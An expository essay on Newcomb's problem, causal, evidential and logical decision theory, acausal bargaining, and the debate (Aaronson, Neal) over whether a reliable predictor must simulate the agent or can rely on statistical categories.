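# Newcomb's problem and whether acausal bargaining requires simulation

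## Newcomb's problem, acausal bargaining and the meanings of "simulation"

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what she wants and believes. An agent chooses between taking one box and taking two, after a Predictor has filled the boxes according to its forecast of her choice. Philosophers have debated the problem since 1969. Acausal bargaining extends the idea to two agents who have no contact with each other and who settle what each will do by reasoning about one another. It is a newer subject, and much of the writing on it has appeared on internet forums. Both depend on one party's forecast of another, and in many versions the forecaster gets its answer by running a simulation. "Simulation" has several meanings, however, and it matters which one an argument needs.

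### The boxes

William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, thought of the problem. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it at a cocktail party through a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal. Nozick published the first paper on it in 1969.

In the usual version, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. (Both boxes were opaque in Nozick's original, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008) point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, but this makes no difference to the structure.) The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before she chooses, the Predictor forecasts her choice. It puts the million in the opaque box if it expects her to take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it expects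 her to take both. Nozick added that it also leaves the box empty if it expects her to leave the choice to chance. Nothing she does afterwards can change the contents. She knows all of this, and that the Predictor has a good record with other people in her position.

| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
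| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking both boxes is that the million is either already in the opaque box or not, and either way the agent who takes both ends up $1,000 better off. Taking both therefore dominates taking one, meaning that it does better in every possible state, and it seems plain that nobody should choose a dominated option. The argument for taking only the opaque box is that nearly everyone who does so finds the million in it, while nearly everyone who takes both finds it empty and leaves with $1,000.

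Nozick returned to the problem in 1974 in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a *Scientific American* column in which Gardner let him answer readers' letters. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box, 37 would take both, and 22 recommended cheating or rejected the problem's conditions. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, by contrast, more professional philosophers favoured two boxes (39.0%) than one (31.2%).

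Whether dominance favors two-boxing depends on how the table is drawn. If the columns are labeled "forecast right" and "forecast wrong", neither act dominates: one-boxing yields $1,000,000 or nothing, two-boxing yields $1,000 or $1,001,000, and an agent who thinks the forecast is probably right should take one box. A natural way to choose between the tables is to allow dominance reasoning only where the probabilities of the columns do not vary with the act. Nozick considered this restriction in his first paper and rejected it because of cases like the following. A man knows that one of two men was his father. One of the two died of a hereditary disease that strikes in one's middle thirties, and the gene for it also brings a bent for scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player. Choosing the academic life would be evidence that he carries the gene, but it would be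 absurd to take up baseball for that reason, since his choice has no effect on who his father was. Nozick therefore held that an act must influence the state, not just be evidence about it, for dominance reasoning to fail. He added that a clear case that resembles a hard one does not decide the hard one unless one can also explain why the hard case is less clear.

### Three decision theories

Causal decision theory (CDT) generalises the argument for taking both boxes into a rule: choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Let *q* be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Her choice cannot alter *q*, so taking one box is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of *q*, so a CDT agent does so however accurate the Predictor is. However, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) note in *Functional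 Decision Theory* that she would gladly bind herself to one-boxing before the Predictor made its forecast, because a commitment at that stage helps cause the million to be there.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) has a different rule: choose the act that, taken as evidence, indicates the best expected outcome. Let *R* be the probability that the forecast is right, and suppose that it is the same for people who take one box and people who take two. Then the two options are worth

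one box: *R* × 1,000,000

both boxes: (1 − *R*) × 1,001,000 + *R* × 1,000 = (1 − *R*) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

and an EDT agent takes one box whenever

*R* × 1,000,000 > (1 − *R*) × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

Collecting terms gives 2,000,000 × *R* > 1,001,000, or *R* > 0.5005. With *R* at 0.9, the expected value is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. With *R* at 0.6, the figures are $600,000 and $401,000. Nozick presumed that at 0.6 everybody would take both boxes, and he thought it crucial that the Predictor be almost certain to be right. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) thinks Nozick misjudged people, and observes that several later authors use a Predictor that is only 90% reliable. If Neal is right, a Predictor only somewhat better than chance is enough to make CDT and EDT disagree.

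*R* is not quite the same as the Predictor's overall record. Suppose that 95 out of 100 people take both boxes. A Predictor that always forecasts "both" is right 95% of the time but wrong about every one-boxer, so its record gives nobody a reason to take one box. Neal also requires that nothing the agent knows should change the probability that the forecast is right, given her choice. An agent with good evidence that the Predictor fails with people like her therefore cannot use the general figure in her calculation.

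Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of more recent theories. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives their common principle as "Choose as if controlling the logical output of your decision algorithm." In functional decision theory, the version that Yudkowsky and Soares defend, the agent thinks of her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. They compare her and the Predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly, both will give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, the Predictor has a representation of the agent's decision function, and if the representation is good, it gives the same output as the function. When she imagines her function returning "one box", she must therefore imagine that the Predictor's representation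 returns it too and that the box is very probably full. If the Predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so she takes one.

LDT's calculation here is the same as EDT's, but the two theories disagree in other cases. Suppose that smoking is harmless, and that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. On the standard formulation, an EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An LDT agent smokes, as a CDT agent does, because the lesion contains no representation of her decision and would be there whatever her decision function returned. An LDT agent therefore has to know something about how a prediction is made, whereas an EDT agent can often rely on its accuracy alone.

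LDT's central operation is working out what would follow if a function returned something other than what it does return, and nobody has a general method for doing this. Arbital concedes the point, but replies that many discussions of CDT take causal counterfactuals as self-evident. The older dispute over whether to take one box or two also continues. Two-boxers grant that they will probably leave with only $1,000, and usually explain this by saying that the Predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the Predictor pays for a predicted act, however the agent arrives at it, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

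### An exchange without contact

Acausal trade replaces the Predictor with a second agent who has something to gain. Armstrong, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, describes it as two agents reaching a deal although they cannot interact causally and, in some cases, are not sure that the other exists. In a toy example from the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion has taken place, one agent values time above all and the other values space. The first may be somewhere with plenty of space and the second somewhere with plenty of time, and no signal can pass between them.

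Suppose each agent cares about what happens in both places and can spend its surplus either on its own goal, for a gain of 1, or on the other's goal, which gives the other a gain of 10. If both spend on the other's goal, each gets 10, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one does, it gets nothing and the other gets 11.

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both cooperate. It also has the same payoff structure as Newcomb's problem, with smaller sums. The other agent's favour corresponds to the full opaque box, and keeping one's surplus to taking the extra $1,000. If *p* is the probability that the other agent makes the same choice, then giving is worth 10*p* and keeping is worth *p* + 11(1 − *p*), so an EDT agent gives when *p* is above 0.55. A CDT agent keeps its surplus at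 any value of *p*. Whether acausal trade ever makes sense thus depends a good deal on one's view of Newcomb's problem. Kovařík (2024) likewise writes in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* that superrationality, Douglas Hofstadter's name for cooperation between players who expect each other to reason alike, generally depends on one-boxing being the right answer.

Nothing outside the two agents enforces the deal. They have no reputation to lose, and neither can retaliate. On the LessWrong account, each cooperates because it knows that the other can somehow predict its behaviour very well. An agent could try to cheat by settling on giving and then keeping the surplus at the last moment, but a good enough predictor would foresee the change of mind. Some of the *Scientific American* readers hoped to trick the Predictor in the same way, by resolving to take one box and then changing their minds,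 and Nozick remarked that they underestimated it.

Acausal bargaining covers any case in which agents with no causal contact settle what each will do by reasoning about one another. It is called trade when both gain. But an agent might also conclude that some distant party will damage what it cares about unless the agent gives way, in which case giving way only avoids harm.

### Four ways to predict a choice

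Nozick did not specify how the Predictor works. In his 1974 version, it may be a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of our brains to check a theory of terrestrial psychology, or it may be God. Yudkowsky and Soares say it could use a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. At least four methods of prediction are worth distinguishing, because they reproduce very different amounts of the agent's thinking.

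The most thorough way to predict the agent's choice is simulation in the strict sense. The Predictor runs a process that goes through her decision steps in enough detail to yield the same choice. In effect, it puts a copy of her in front of two imaginary boxes and sees what the copy does. Neal points out that it would also have to simulate her physical surroundings, perhaps including the coins she flips.

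A coarse model of her decision procedure omits most of those steps. If the Predictor knows that she accepts the dominance argument and acts on the arguments she accepts, it can forecast "both boxes" and ignore everything else she will think. People seem to form strong views about Newcomb's problem, so according to Arbital, a look at someone's brain a few hours earlier could plausibly give a very accurate forecast. The method fails when she changes her mind for a reason the model leaves out.

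The Predictor might instead prove what she will do. For this it needs an exact description of her procedure, but it doesn't need to run it. Suppose the agent is a simple program that computes the CDT values of the two options and prints the name of the better one. The calculation above showed that taking both boxes has a CDT value $1,000 higher for every value of *q*. This proves that the program will print "both" for every *q*, without anyone having run it.

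Finally, the Predictor may rely on a statistical rule, which contains none of the agent's reasoning. It sorts people into categories and predicts that each person will do what most people in their category have done before. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, and leaves the opaque box empty if she says yes. He objects that this is no longer Newcomb's problem. The contestant knows what she was asked and how philosophy students choose, so she can work out that the box is empty before she decides. A statistical rule can support a genuine Newcomb problem only if the agent cannot infer the prediction from her own category.

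All four methods use a model of the agent, meaning any representation used to forecast her, but only the method that runs through her decision steps is a simulation. Everyday usage is looser. *Gems from the Wiki Acausal Trade*, another version of the LessWrong entry, describes two agents with similar minds, each of which knows that its own mental processes "approximately simulate" the other's. But an agent that is only making its own decision is not running anything to forecast anyone, and it may have no representation of the other agent beyond the belief that the two are alike.

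### Who models whom

It also matters which parties have a model. In bargaining, the other party has the Predictor's role, and there are four possible cases.

| Who has a model of whom | Example |
|---|---|
| Only the Predictor models the agent | The Predictor examines the agent and fills the boxes |
| Only the agent models the Predictor | The agent has studied a distant party that has no information about her |
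| Each models the other | Two distant agents each work out what the other would do in return for a favour |
| Neither models the other | Two strangers each believe that people in their position tend to decide alike |

In Newcomb's problem, the Predictor models the agent, but she does not model it. She knows how accurate it is and what rule it follows in filling the box only because the problem states both, and she does not have to find out anything about how it reasons.

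Writers on acausal bargaining usually have in mind the case in which each party models the other. Neither is told how accurate the other's predictions are or what rule the other follows, so each has to work out how the other's behavior would vary with its own. On the LessWrong account, an agent may even have to estimate the probability that a suitable partner exists.

The two remaining cases receive less attention. If only the agent has a model, the other party can predict her choice no better than chance. At *R* = 0.5, the expected payoff in Newcomb's problem is $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. If neither party has a model, their choices may still be linked. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) holds that two evidential decision makers could cooperate without interacting if they believed they were likely to reach the same decision,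 whereas causal decision makers would not.

These cases raise three questions. Must a Predictor simulate the agent, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests in calling the task "you-complete", or would a model that takes less computation be enough? Does two-way bargaining require each party to simulate the other? Does a threat give an agent any reason to comply if she cannot simulate the party making it?

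## The view that reliable prediction requires simulating the agent

In a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson argued that a reliable Predictor must contain a copy of the agent. He had earlier thought Newcomb's problem contradictory, because if a Predictor could foresee someone's choice, that person would not really be choosing. The new argument allowed him to recommend taking one box without supposing that the choice affects the past.

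### From counting letters to making a copy

The argument starts from people's freedom to base a decision on any fact about themselves. Aaronson imagines someone at the boxes who remembers a patronising counsellor at summer camp and the candy bars he objected to. She counts the letters in the camp's name, the counsellor's name and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To predict this, the Predictor would have to know that she would think of the counsellor, what his name was, and that she would decide by counting letters. Nobody can say in advance which of her memories and feelings will matter, so a Predictor that is right whatever she does must model all of them, along with how she gets from one thought to the next.

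Aaronson then defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. A perfect simulation of a person is that person, he says, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. His reason, given in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013), is that there seems to be no operational difference between a perfect predictor of someone's actions and a second copy of her, since both respond to every situation exactly as she would.

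The term "you-complete" comes from computational complexity theory, where a problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and solving it would suffice to solve every other problem in the class. Aaronson also compares the Predictor's task to the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. Anyone who could always solve the halting problem could also find out whether a program ever reaches a particular state, by modifying the program to stop only when it reaches that state and checking whether the modified version stops. Forecasting a person's choice of boxes could similarly answer other questions about that person. For example, if she chooses based on whether her first-grade teacher's name has an even number of letters, the forecast would reveal whether it does.

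When Aaronson presented the argument in a course, a student objected that a machine able to simulate one person could presumably simulate others, and so would be all of them at once. Aaronson replied, in *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, that the simulation has to bring a copy of the agent into being but may create other things as well. In that case the task is "you-hard", meaning at least as hard as predicting everything about the agent.

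### What she could do and what she does

Completeness is about a problem's hardest cases. Solving the halting problem requires being right about every program, including those written to answer some other question, but the Predictor only has to be right about the people it meets, most of whom do not choose by counting letters.

One of Aaronson's blog readers objected that forecasting the choice might require predicting only a small part of the brain. Aaronson answered that the agent could, if she wished, make the choice depend on the rest. This shows that some agents could defeat a Predictor with a limited model, but not that the agent now at the boxes will. Another reader doubted that people can base a choice on just any aspect of their experience, since their powers of computation are limited. Aaronson then narrowed the requirement, so that the Predictor must be able to forecast the choice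 and anything else about the agent or her surroundings that might affect it. He still thought that this would create another instance of her, at least at the moment of choosing. But if she has long since accepted the dominance argument, very little may affect her choice. Soares holds more generally that the Predictor need model only her decision procedure.

The argument is also much weaker for a Predictor that makes mistakes. Aaronson agreed in his lecture that limited data would probably predict most people well most of the time. He once wrote a simple program that guessed which of two keys a person would press next from patterns in their earlier presses. It was right about 70% of the time, and he couldn't beat it himself although he knew how it worked, but one student held it to exactly 50%. Brain scans have not done better so far. Aaronson cites an experiment that predicted which of two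 buttons people would press, four or more seconds ahead, with about 60% success. CDT and EDT disagree even about a Predictor this crude, which contains no copy of anyone. Aaronson's argument is about a Predictor that has never been wrong and would have predicted the student correctly too.

Tossing a coin does not get around such a Predictor, in Aaronson's view. Suppose that the agent takes one box with probability *p*, and that the Predictor, knowing *p* but not the result of the toss, fills the opaque box with probability *p*. Her expected payoff is

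1,000,000 × *p* + 1,000 × (1 − *p*),

which is highest when *p* is 1. A Predictor that knows the probabilities of her choices is therefore enough to give her a reason to take one box. However, Neal points out that its accuracy can then be as low as one half, as it is when she tosses a fair coin.

### Neal's version

The statistician Radford Neal had the same idea independently. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), he recalls writing a paper on it twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected. He writes that the case for taking both boxes would convince him, except that philosophers have overlooked how the Predictor makes such accurate forecasts. Some of our actions are easy to predict, he argues, but others depend on so much of what we remember and want that only a process that tracks nearly all of it could forecast them accurately,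 and for at least some people the choice of boxes must be like this. Neal thinks anyone with another mechanism in mind should at least hint at how it would work without simulation or backward causation.

By August 2026 Neal had narrowed the claim. He now allows that a Predictor could do fairly well by sorting people into statistical categories, and recommends taking both boxes in that case. But he argues that near-perfect accuracy, such as *R* = 0.9999, requires the Predictor to run the person's thoughts forward. A detailed record of her brain will not closely resemble the record of anyone the Predictor has met before, so patterns found in other people are of little help in using it. Her choice might depend on whether an old memory happens to surface, or on whether her pencil lead breaks in the middle of a calculation.

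Neal's argument relies less than Aaronson's on what people could do, because it needs only a few participants who actually waver. If one participant in a hundred wavers, and a Predictor without a simulation can only guess what those participants will choose, it will be wrong about half of them. Its overall accuracy therefore cannot exceed 0.995.

It is unclear whether anyone could build the simulation, but computing power need not be the obstacle. Aaronson notes that a program running for about *n*^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes *n*² steps, so a Predictor needs only a little more computing power than the agent. Getting the necessary information about the agent is harder. Classical physics would allow the Predictor to measure her brain with arbitrary precision, but in quantum mechanics the no-cloning theorem rules out copying an unknown state without disturbing it. The Predictor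 might still be able to copy what it needs if her choice depends only on coarse features such as the strengths of her synapses. Neither Aaronson nor Neal claims to know whether her choice depends only on such features. Neal guesses that a simulation could be quite similar to the person, but that for some people it would have a significant chance of choosing differently. If so, there may be no near-perfect Predictor of human beings. His argument supports only the claim that any such Predictor would simulate them.

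The difficulty disappears for a program on an ordinary digital computer, because a Predictor could copy its exact state, run the copy on a faster machine in the same artificial surroundings, and predict its choice perfectly. Neal does not regard this as the standard Newcomb problem, which concerns human beings, and he is not sure whether two identical runs would be two conscious beings or one.

### Choosing without knowing which one she is

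Neal assumes functionalism, the view that something is a mind because of how its states work, not what it is made of. On that view, a detailed enough simulation of a person is conscious and cannot tell from its thoughts that it is a simulation. The agent at the boxes therefore has self-locating uncertainty, meaning that she knows there is an original and a simulation but not which of them she is. Aaronson remarks that pinching herself won't help, because the simulation also pinches itself and feels the same thing.

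Events happen in the usual order: the simulation chooses, the Predictor fills the real boxes, and then the original chooses. If the agent is the original, her choice comes too late to affect the contents. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the Predictor to put in the million or leave it out. Assume that either way she wants the original to have as much money as possible. The original then receives the following amounts:

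| | She is the original; the simulation took one box | She is the original; the simulation took both | She is the simulation; the original will take one box | She is the simulation; the original will take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

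Taking both boxes no longer dominates. It is better by $1,000 if she is the original and worse by $1,000,000 if she is the simulation, whatever the other one does. Let *s* be her credence, or degree of belief, that she is the simulation. CDT recommends taking one box when

*s* × 1,000,000 > (1 − *s*) × 1,000.

Collecting terms gives 1,001,000 × *s* > 1,000, or *s* > 1/1001. With one original and one simulation that she cannot tell apart, Neal sets *s* at 1/2. The advantage of taking one box is then $500,000 − $500 = $499,500. The threshold is low because the opaque box may hold a thousand times as much as the transparent one. If the transparent box held $100,000, the threshold would be 1/11.

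*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post by a mathematics student who had not seen the earlier versions, makes the same recommendation. It asserts that "a reliable predictor is almost certainly a reliable simulator", sets *s* at 1/2, and assumes the other instance is equally likely to take one box or both. On those assumptions, taking one box is worth $750,250 and taking both is worth $250,750, again a difference of $499,500.

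EDT also recommends one box here, but its advantage depends on the Predictor's accuracy: it is $999,000 × *R*, or nearly $999,000 when *R* is close to 1. This differs from CDT's figure of $499,500 because EDT also treats her choice as evidence about what the other one does. If both follow CDT's advice, the original also ends up with $999,000 more than if both had taken two boxes.

Some readers of the student's post suspected that it relied on backward causation under another name. Neal, in a comment on *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, replied that the original and the simulation can count as two people making two decisions, one of which comes before the Predictor acts. An agent who doesn't know which of the two they are is like someone who knows they descend from a famous person but not whether they are a grandchild or a great-grandchild, and CDT can handle that kind of uncertainty.

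Neal also answers one of Nozick's arguments for taking both boxes, in which a friend who can see into the boxes would certainly advise taking both. Neal replies that if the agent is the simulation, the friend may not be there. If the friend is there and understands the situation, he will advise taking only one box, because he has no better way than the agent does of knowing that the boxes in front of him are the real ones.

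*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* applies the same reasoning to counterfactual mugging, in which a Predictor tosses a coin. After tails, it asks the agent for $100. After heads, it pays her $1,000,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid after tails. Under CDT, an agent who has seen tails should normally refuse, since paying gains her nothing. But if the Predictor makes its forecast by simulating her after heads and showing the simulation tails, an agent who sees tails may be that simulation. If the probability *s* that she is the simulation is 1/2, paying is worth $500,000 − $50 = $499,950 more than refusing.

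### Several unreliable simulations

A Predictor that cannot simulate the agent perfectly might run several simulations with small random differences and predict the choice that most of them make. In Neal's example with three simulations, an agent who knows about them has a 1/4 chance of being the original.

Suppose she is sure the others will all take one box. If she is a simulation, the other two simulations already form a majority, so her choice doesn't change the forecast. If she is the original, taking both boxes gains her $1,000. CDT therefore favours taking both by an expected $250. But if all four reason this way, the box will be empty.

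Neal's solution is for her to randomise. Let *p* be the probability with which she and each of the others take one box. Her choice affects the forecast only if she is a simulation and the other two simulations split, which they do with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The gain from taking one box is

(3/4) × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × 1,000,000 − (1/4) × 1,000.

It is zero when *p*(1 − *p*) = 1/6000, and the larger solution is *p* = 0.99983. At that value she has no reason to regret either result of randomising. It is also the value that an outside observer would choose to maximise the original's expected winnings, which come to $1,000,000.08. The extra eight cents matter only in principle. Neal takes them to refute the idea that the original and the simulations are one person who must always make the same choice. (Nozick's rule against randomising would block this solution, but Neal considers it as arbitrary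 as a rule against using logarithms.)

The same formula also allows a much worse result, in which the original leaves with only $1,000. If she expects the others to take both boxes, her choice again makes no difference to the forecast, so under CDT she should take both as well. She should take one box under CDT only if she thinks the chance of a split between the other two simulations is above 1/3000. Using a single simulation avoids this problem, because its choice always determines the forecast. Whether CDT favors taking one box therefore depends on how the Predictor uses its simulations as well as on whether it has any.

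### Consciousness, concern and viewpoint

Someone who rejects functionalism may think that a simulation is a philosophical "zombie", which behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. The agent knows that she has experiences, so on this view she can conclude that she is the original and take both boxes. Neal agrees that if simulations are zombies, he would treat them like prediction by statistical categories, and CDT would again recommend taking both boxes. He assumes functionalism without arguing for it. But because the threshold is low, the agent needs to be very confident that functionalism is false to justify taking both boxes. Suppose she gives it a 1% chance of being true, and divides that 1% equally between being the original and being the simulation. Then *s* is 0.005, and taking one box is still better by $5,000 − $995 = $4,005.

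A more serious difficulty is that the simulation may not care what the original receives. The simulation will never spend the money, and the Predictor will presumably switch it off once it has chosen. Neal agrees that an agent who would not care about the original if she were the simulation should decide as though she were the original, and CDT then recommends taking both boxes. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* acknowledges that its argument may fail here, and adds only that a designer would want to build an agent that cares about the original.

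Aaronson assumes that the simulation and the original "share common interests". Neal argues for something similar. He thinks it would be bizarre for the simulation not to care what happens to the original, because their thoughts are almost the same and the simulation is never sure that it isn't the original. He also doubts that such indifference is coherent, because who "I" am changes from minute to minute, and an agent who cared only about whoever she is now would have no reason to care about her own future. This comparison is not very convincing, because a person's future self will remember her present choice and live with its results, while the original will remember nothing of what the simulation did.

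Neal's 2006 suggestion is better. He supposes that the agent had always meant to give the money to a worthy charity, so her goal does not mention herself and is the same whether she is the original or the simulation. The argument also works if the simulation cares much less about the original's money than the original does. Suppose that the simulation values a dollar for the original at a fraction *c* of what the original would. With *s* at 1/2, taking one box is better whenever *c* × 1,000,000 > 1,000, that is, whenever *c* is above one thousandth. The objection therefore succeeds only against an agent who is almost entirely selfish and whose selfishness does not extend to her own duplicate. The usual statement of Newcomb's problem, in which she wants as much money as possible for herself, leaves open whether she is selfish in this way.

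The argument also requires a simulation detailed enough to share the agent's viewpoint. A Predictor might simulate her reasoning about the boxes but not the itch on her arm. If she has an itch and knows the simulation has none, she knows she is the original. Neal replies that a simulation good enough for near-perfect accuracy would be hard to tell from the real thing. He finds it difficult to imagine one that is indistinguishable from the inside but right only 70% of the time, unless the errors arise later, for instance because a careless assistant fills the wrong boxes.

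The simulation would also need to be detailed if the agent checks for signs that she is simulated. Suppose she would look for an itch before choosing and take both boxes if she found one. If the real agent has an itch but the simulated agent does not, the simulated agent would conclude that she was simulated and take one box, so the forecast would be wrong. The Predictor therefore has to reproduce every detail the agent would check, but it can leave out the rest.

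The simulation has to be convincing only until the agent chooses. In the comments on Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, one reader asked what the simulated agent will find on opening the box. Another suggested that the Predictor could end the simulation at that point, since it already has its answer. A reader of the earlier blog post worried that whoever runs a simulated world could wait for the choice before deciding what the boxes contain. Aaronson replied that even a simulated agent is trying to maximise the earnings of the original, whose boxes obey ordinary physical laws.

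One may still object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because the agent is supposed to know that the boxes are already full or empty, and someone who may be the simulation does not know that. Neal leaves open whether the case counts as a Newcomb problem. He says that if it does not, no Newcomb problem with a near-perfect Predictor is possible, and that if it does, taking one box is the right choice and CDT recommends it.

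## The view that the predictor needs only something correlated with the choice

Insurers predict accidents from a driver's age and address without knowing how the driver thinks. A Predictor in Newcomb's problem could likewise use any observable fact that correlates with one choice or the other. Neal believes that near-perfect prediction requires a simulation, but he also describes how a less accurate Predictor could do without one. Supporters of logical decision theory (LDT) describe another Predictor that may not need a simulation, because it reasons about how the agent decides. Such a Predictor gives the agent a different kind of reason to take one box.

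### Forecasts from height, schooling and brain size

Neal's Predictor examines each participant briefly before it fills the boxes. It might record height, weight and head size, look up grades and place of birth, or take a crude measurement of the brain. It then assigns the participant to a category, such as people who were born in North America, have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1300 cm³. An attribute can help the Predictor without influencing the choice. Height probably has little effect on how anyone thinks about the boxes, but shorter people are more often women, and women may choose differently from men on average.

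The simplest rule would be to forecast whatever most people in the category do. But Neal wants the Predictor to be right equally often about one-boxers and two-boxers, which takes some randomising. Suppose that 80% of people are in category A, where 5% take one box, and 20% are in category B, where 55% do. Overall, 15% of people take one box. If the Predictor always forecasts "both" for A and "one" for B, it is right about 73.3% of the one-boxers and 89.4% of the two-boxers. To even these out, it forecasts "one" for everyone in B and for a random 13.9% of people in A. Its accuracy is then

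one-boxers: (0.139 × 0.05 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.55 × 0.2) / 0.15 = 0.770

two-boxers: (0.861 × 0.95 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.45 × 0.2) / 0.85 = 0.770

No other rule does better with these two categories. In a second example, with three categories, the maximum accuracy is 0.707. In a third, where nine people in ten belong to a category with no one-boxers, it is 0.941. EDT and CDT disagree whenever the accuracy *R* is above 0.5005, so they disagree in all three examples. However, Neal made up the proportions, and nobody has measured the real ones.

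Measuring them would take some deceit. People's answers to a hypothetical question are a poor guide to what they would do with real money, so the Predictor has to convince a large sample that they face the real problem, and at first it has to lie about its accuracy. If the data don't support that claim, it tries a lower figure on new people until the claimed figure matches the data. Neal concedes that there may be no such figure above 0.5005, but thinks this unlikely. Using many attributes is also feasible. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give more than a million categories, far too many to sample one by one, but a statistical model with only pairwise interactions needs just 231 parameters.

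The nearest thing to real evidence is a 1992 experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, which Neal discusses. They asked 40 people several dozen questions about Prisoner's Dilemmas, then told them that an MIT program had used their answers to predict their choice in a Newcomb problem. The participants were also told that 92% of earlier one-boxers had found the larger prize, compared with 17% of two-boxers. The program did not exist, but 65% of the participants took one box. Afterwards, Shafir and Tversky found a simple rule that would have correctly classified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers from their earlier answers. The rule would probably be less accurate for other people, because they chose it after seeing these 40 people's choices. The prize was also only about a dollar. Still, the rule could lose most of its apparent advantage over chance and its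 accuracy would remain above 0.5005.

### How much the agent can know

EDT uses the agent's own probability that the forecast is right, given her choice and everything else she knows. Suppose she knows that she is in category A and that the Predictor forecasts "one" for 13.9% of people in that category. The chance that her opaque box is full is then 13.9% whatever she does, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. If she doesn't know her category, taking one box is evidence that she is in B, and the general figure of 0.770 applies to her. She could plausibly not know her category if it depends on brain volume or genes.

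She may also know her category but not how people in it choose, so her own choice is a sample of one from the category. Neal calculates what she should believe when *R* is 0.7 and she begins with no opinion about how common one-boxing is. With two equally large categories, her probability that the forecast is right stays at 0.7. If the categories contain 80% and 20% of people, it is 0.717 if she is in the larger one and 0.631 if she is in the smaller. She also knows things about herself that the Predictor does not, such as whether she got a headache while deliberating. If only 20% of people share such a characteristic with her, her probability falls to 0.562 with two equally large categories.

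All of these figures are above 0.5005. In the most lopsided case that Neal tabulates, an agent in the smaller category starts with different expectations about the two categories, but thinks two-boxing is more common in both. Her probability that the forecast is right is 0.769 if she takes one box and only 0.287 if she takes both. Her expected payoff under EDT is still higher for one box ($769,000) than for both ($714,000). These cases are simplified, and nobody could do the calculation for everything a real person knows about herself. But they suggest that EDT and CDT can conflict even without a fantastic Predictor.

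### The impersonal Newcomb problem

Neal argues that one should take both boxes when the Predictor relies on categories. His first example gives some idea of why:

| | Category A | Category B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who take one box | 5% | 55% | 15% |
| Chance that the opaque box is full | 13.9% | 100% | 31.1% |
| Average winnings of one-boxers | $139,000 | $1,000,000 | $770,000 |
| Average winnings of two-boxers | $140,000 | $1,001,000 | $231,000 |

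One-boxers win much more on average, but within each category two-boxers average $1,000 more, because everyone in a category has the same chance of a full box. One-boxers do better overall only because a larger share of them are in B, where a full box is more likely.

Neal's "impersonal" Newcomb problem has just one category. The Predictor finds out which choice most people in some population would make. If most would take one box, it puts the million in every participant's opaque box, and otherwise it leaves them all empty. Participants know the size of the majority, say 80%, but not which choice it favours. An agent who regards herself as typical, and who at first thinks the two possibilities equally likely, can treat her own choice as evidence. If she takes one box, her probability that the box is full is

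(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

By the same reasoning, if she takes both, her probability that the opaque box is empty is 0.8. EDT therefore values one box at $800,000 and both at $201,000. But everyone's opaque box has the same contents. If most people take one box, one-boxers get $1,000,000 and two-boxers get $1,001,000. If most take both, one-boxers get nothing and two-boxers get $1,000. One-boxers often challenge two-boxers by asking, "Why ain'cha rich?", but that challenge fails here because two-boxers always end up $1,000 richer than one-boxers, despite EDT's lower valuation of taking both.

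Neal suggests why her choice might match the majority's, imagining that the population is the adults of Toronto. The climate may affect how people there think, many of them may be related, or a book from a local shop may have influenced her and others. She cannot list all the possible influences, but whatever they are, they have already affected the Predictor's data. Taking both boxes is better whichever of them is real, so she does not need to know which it is. Neal thinks the same is true of the standard problem when the Predictor uses categories.

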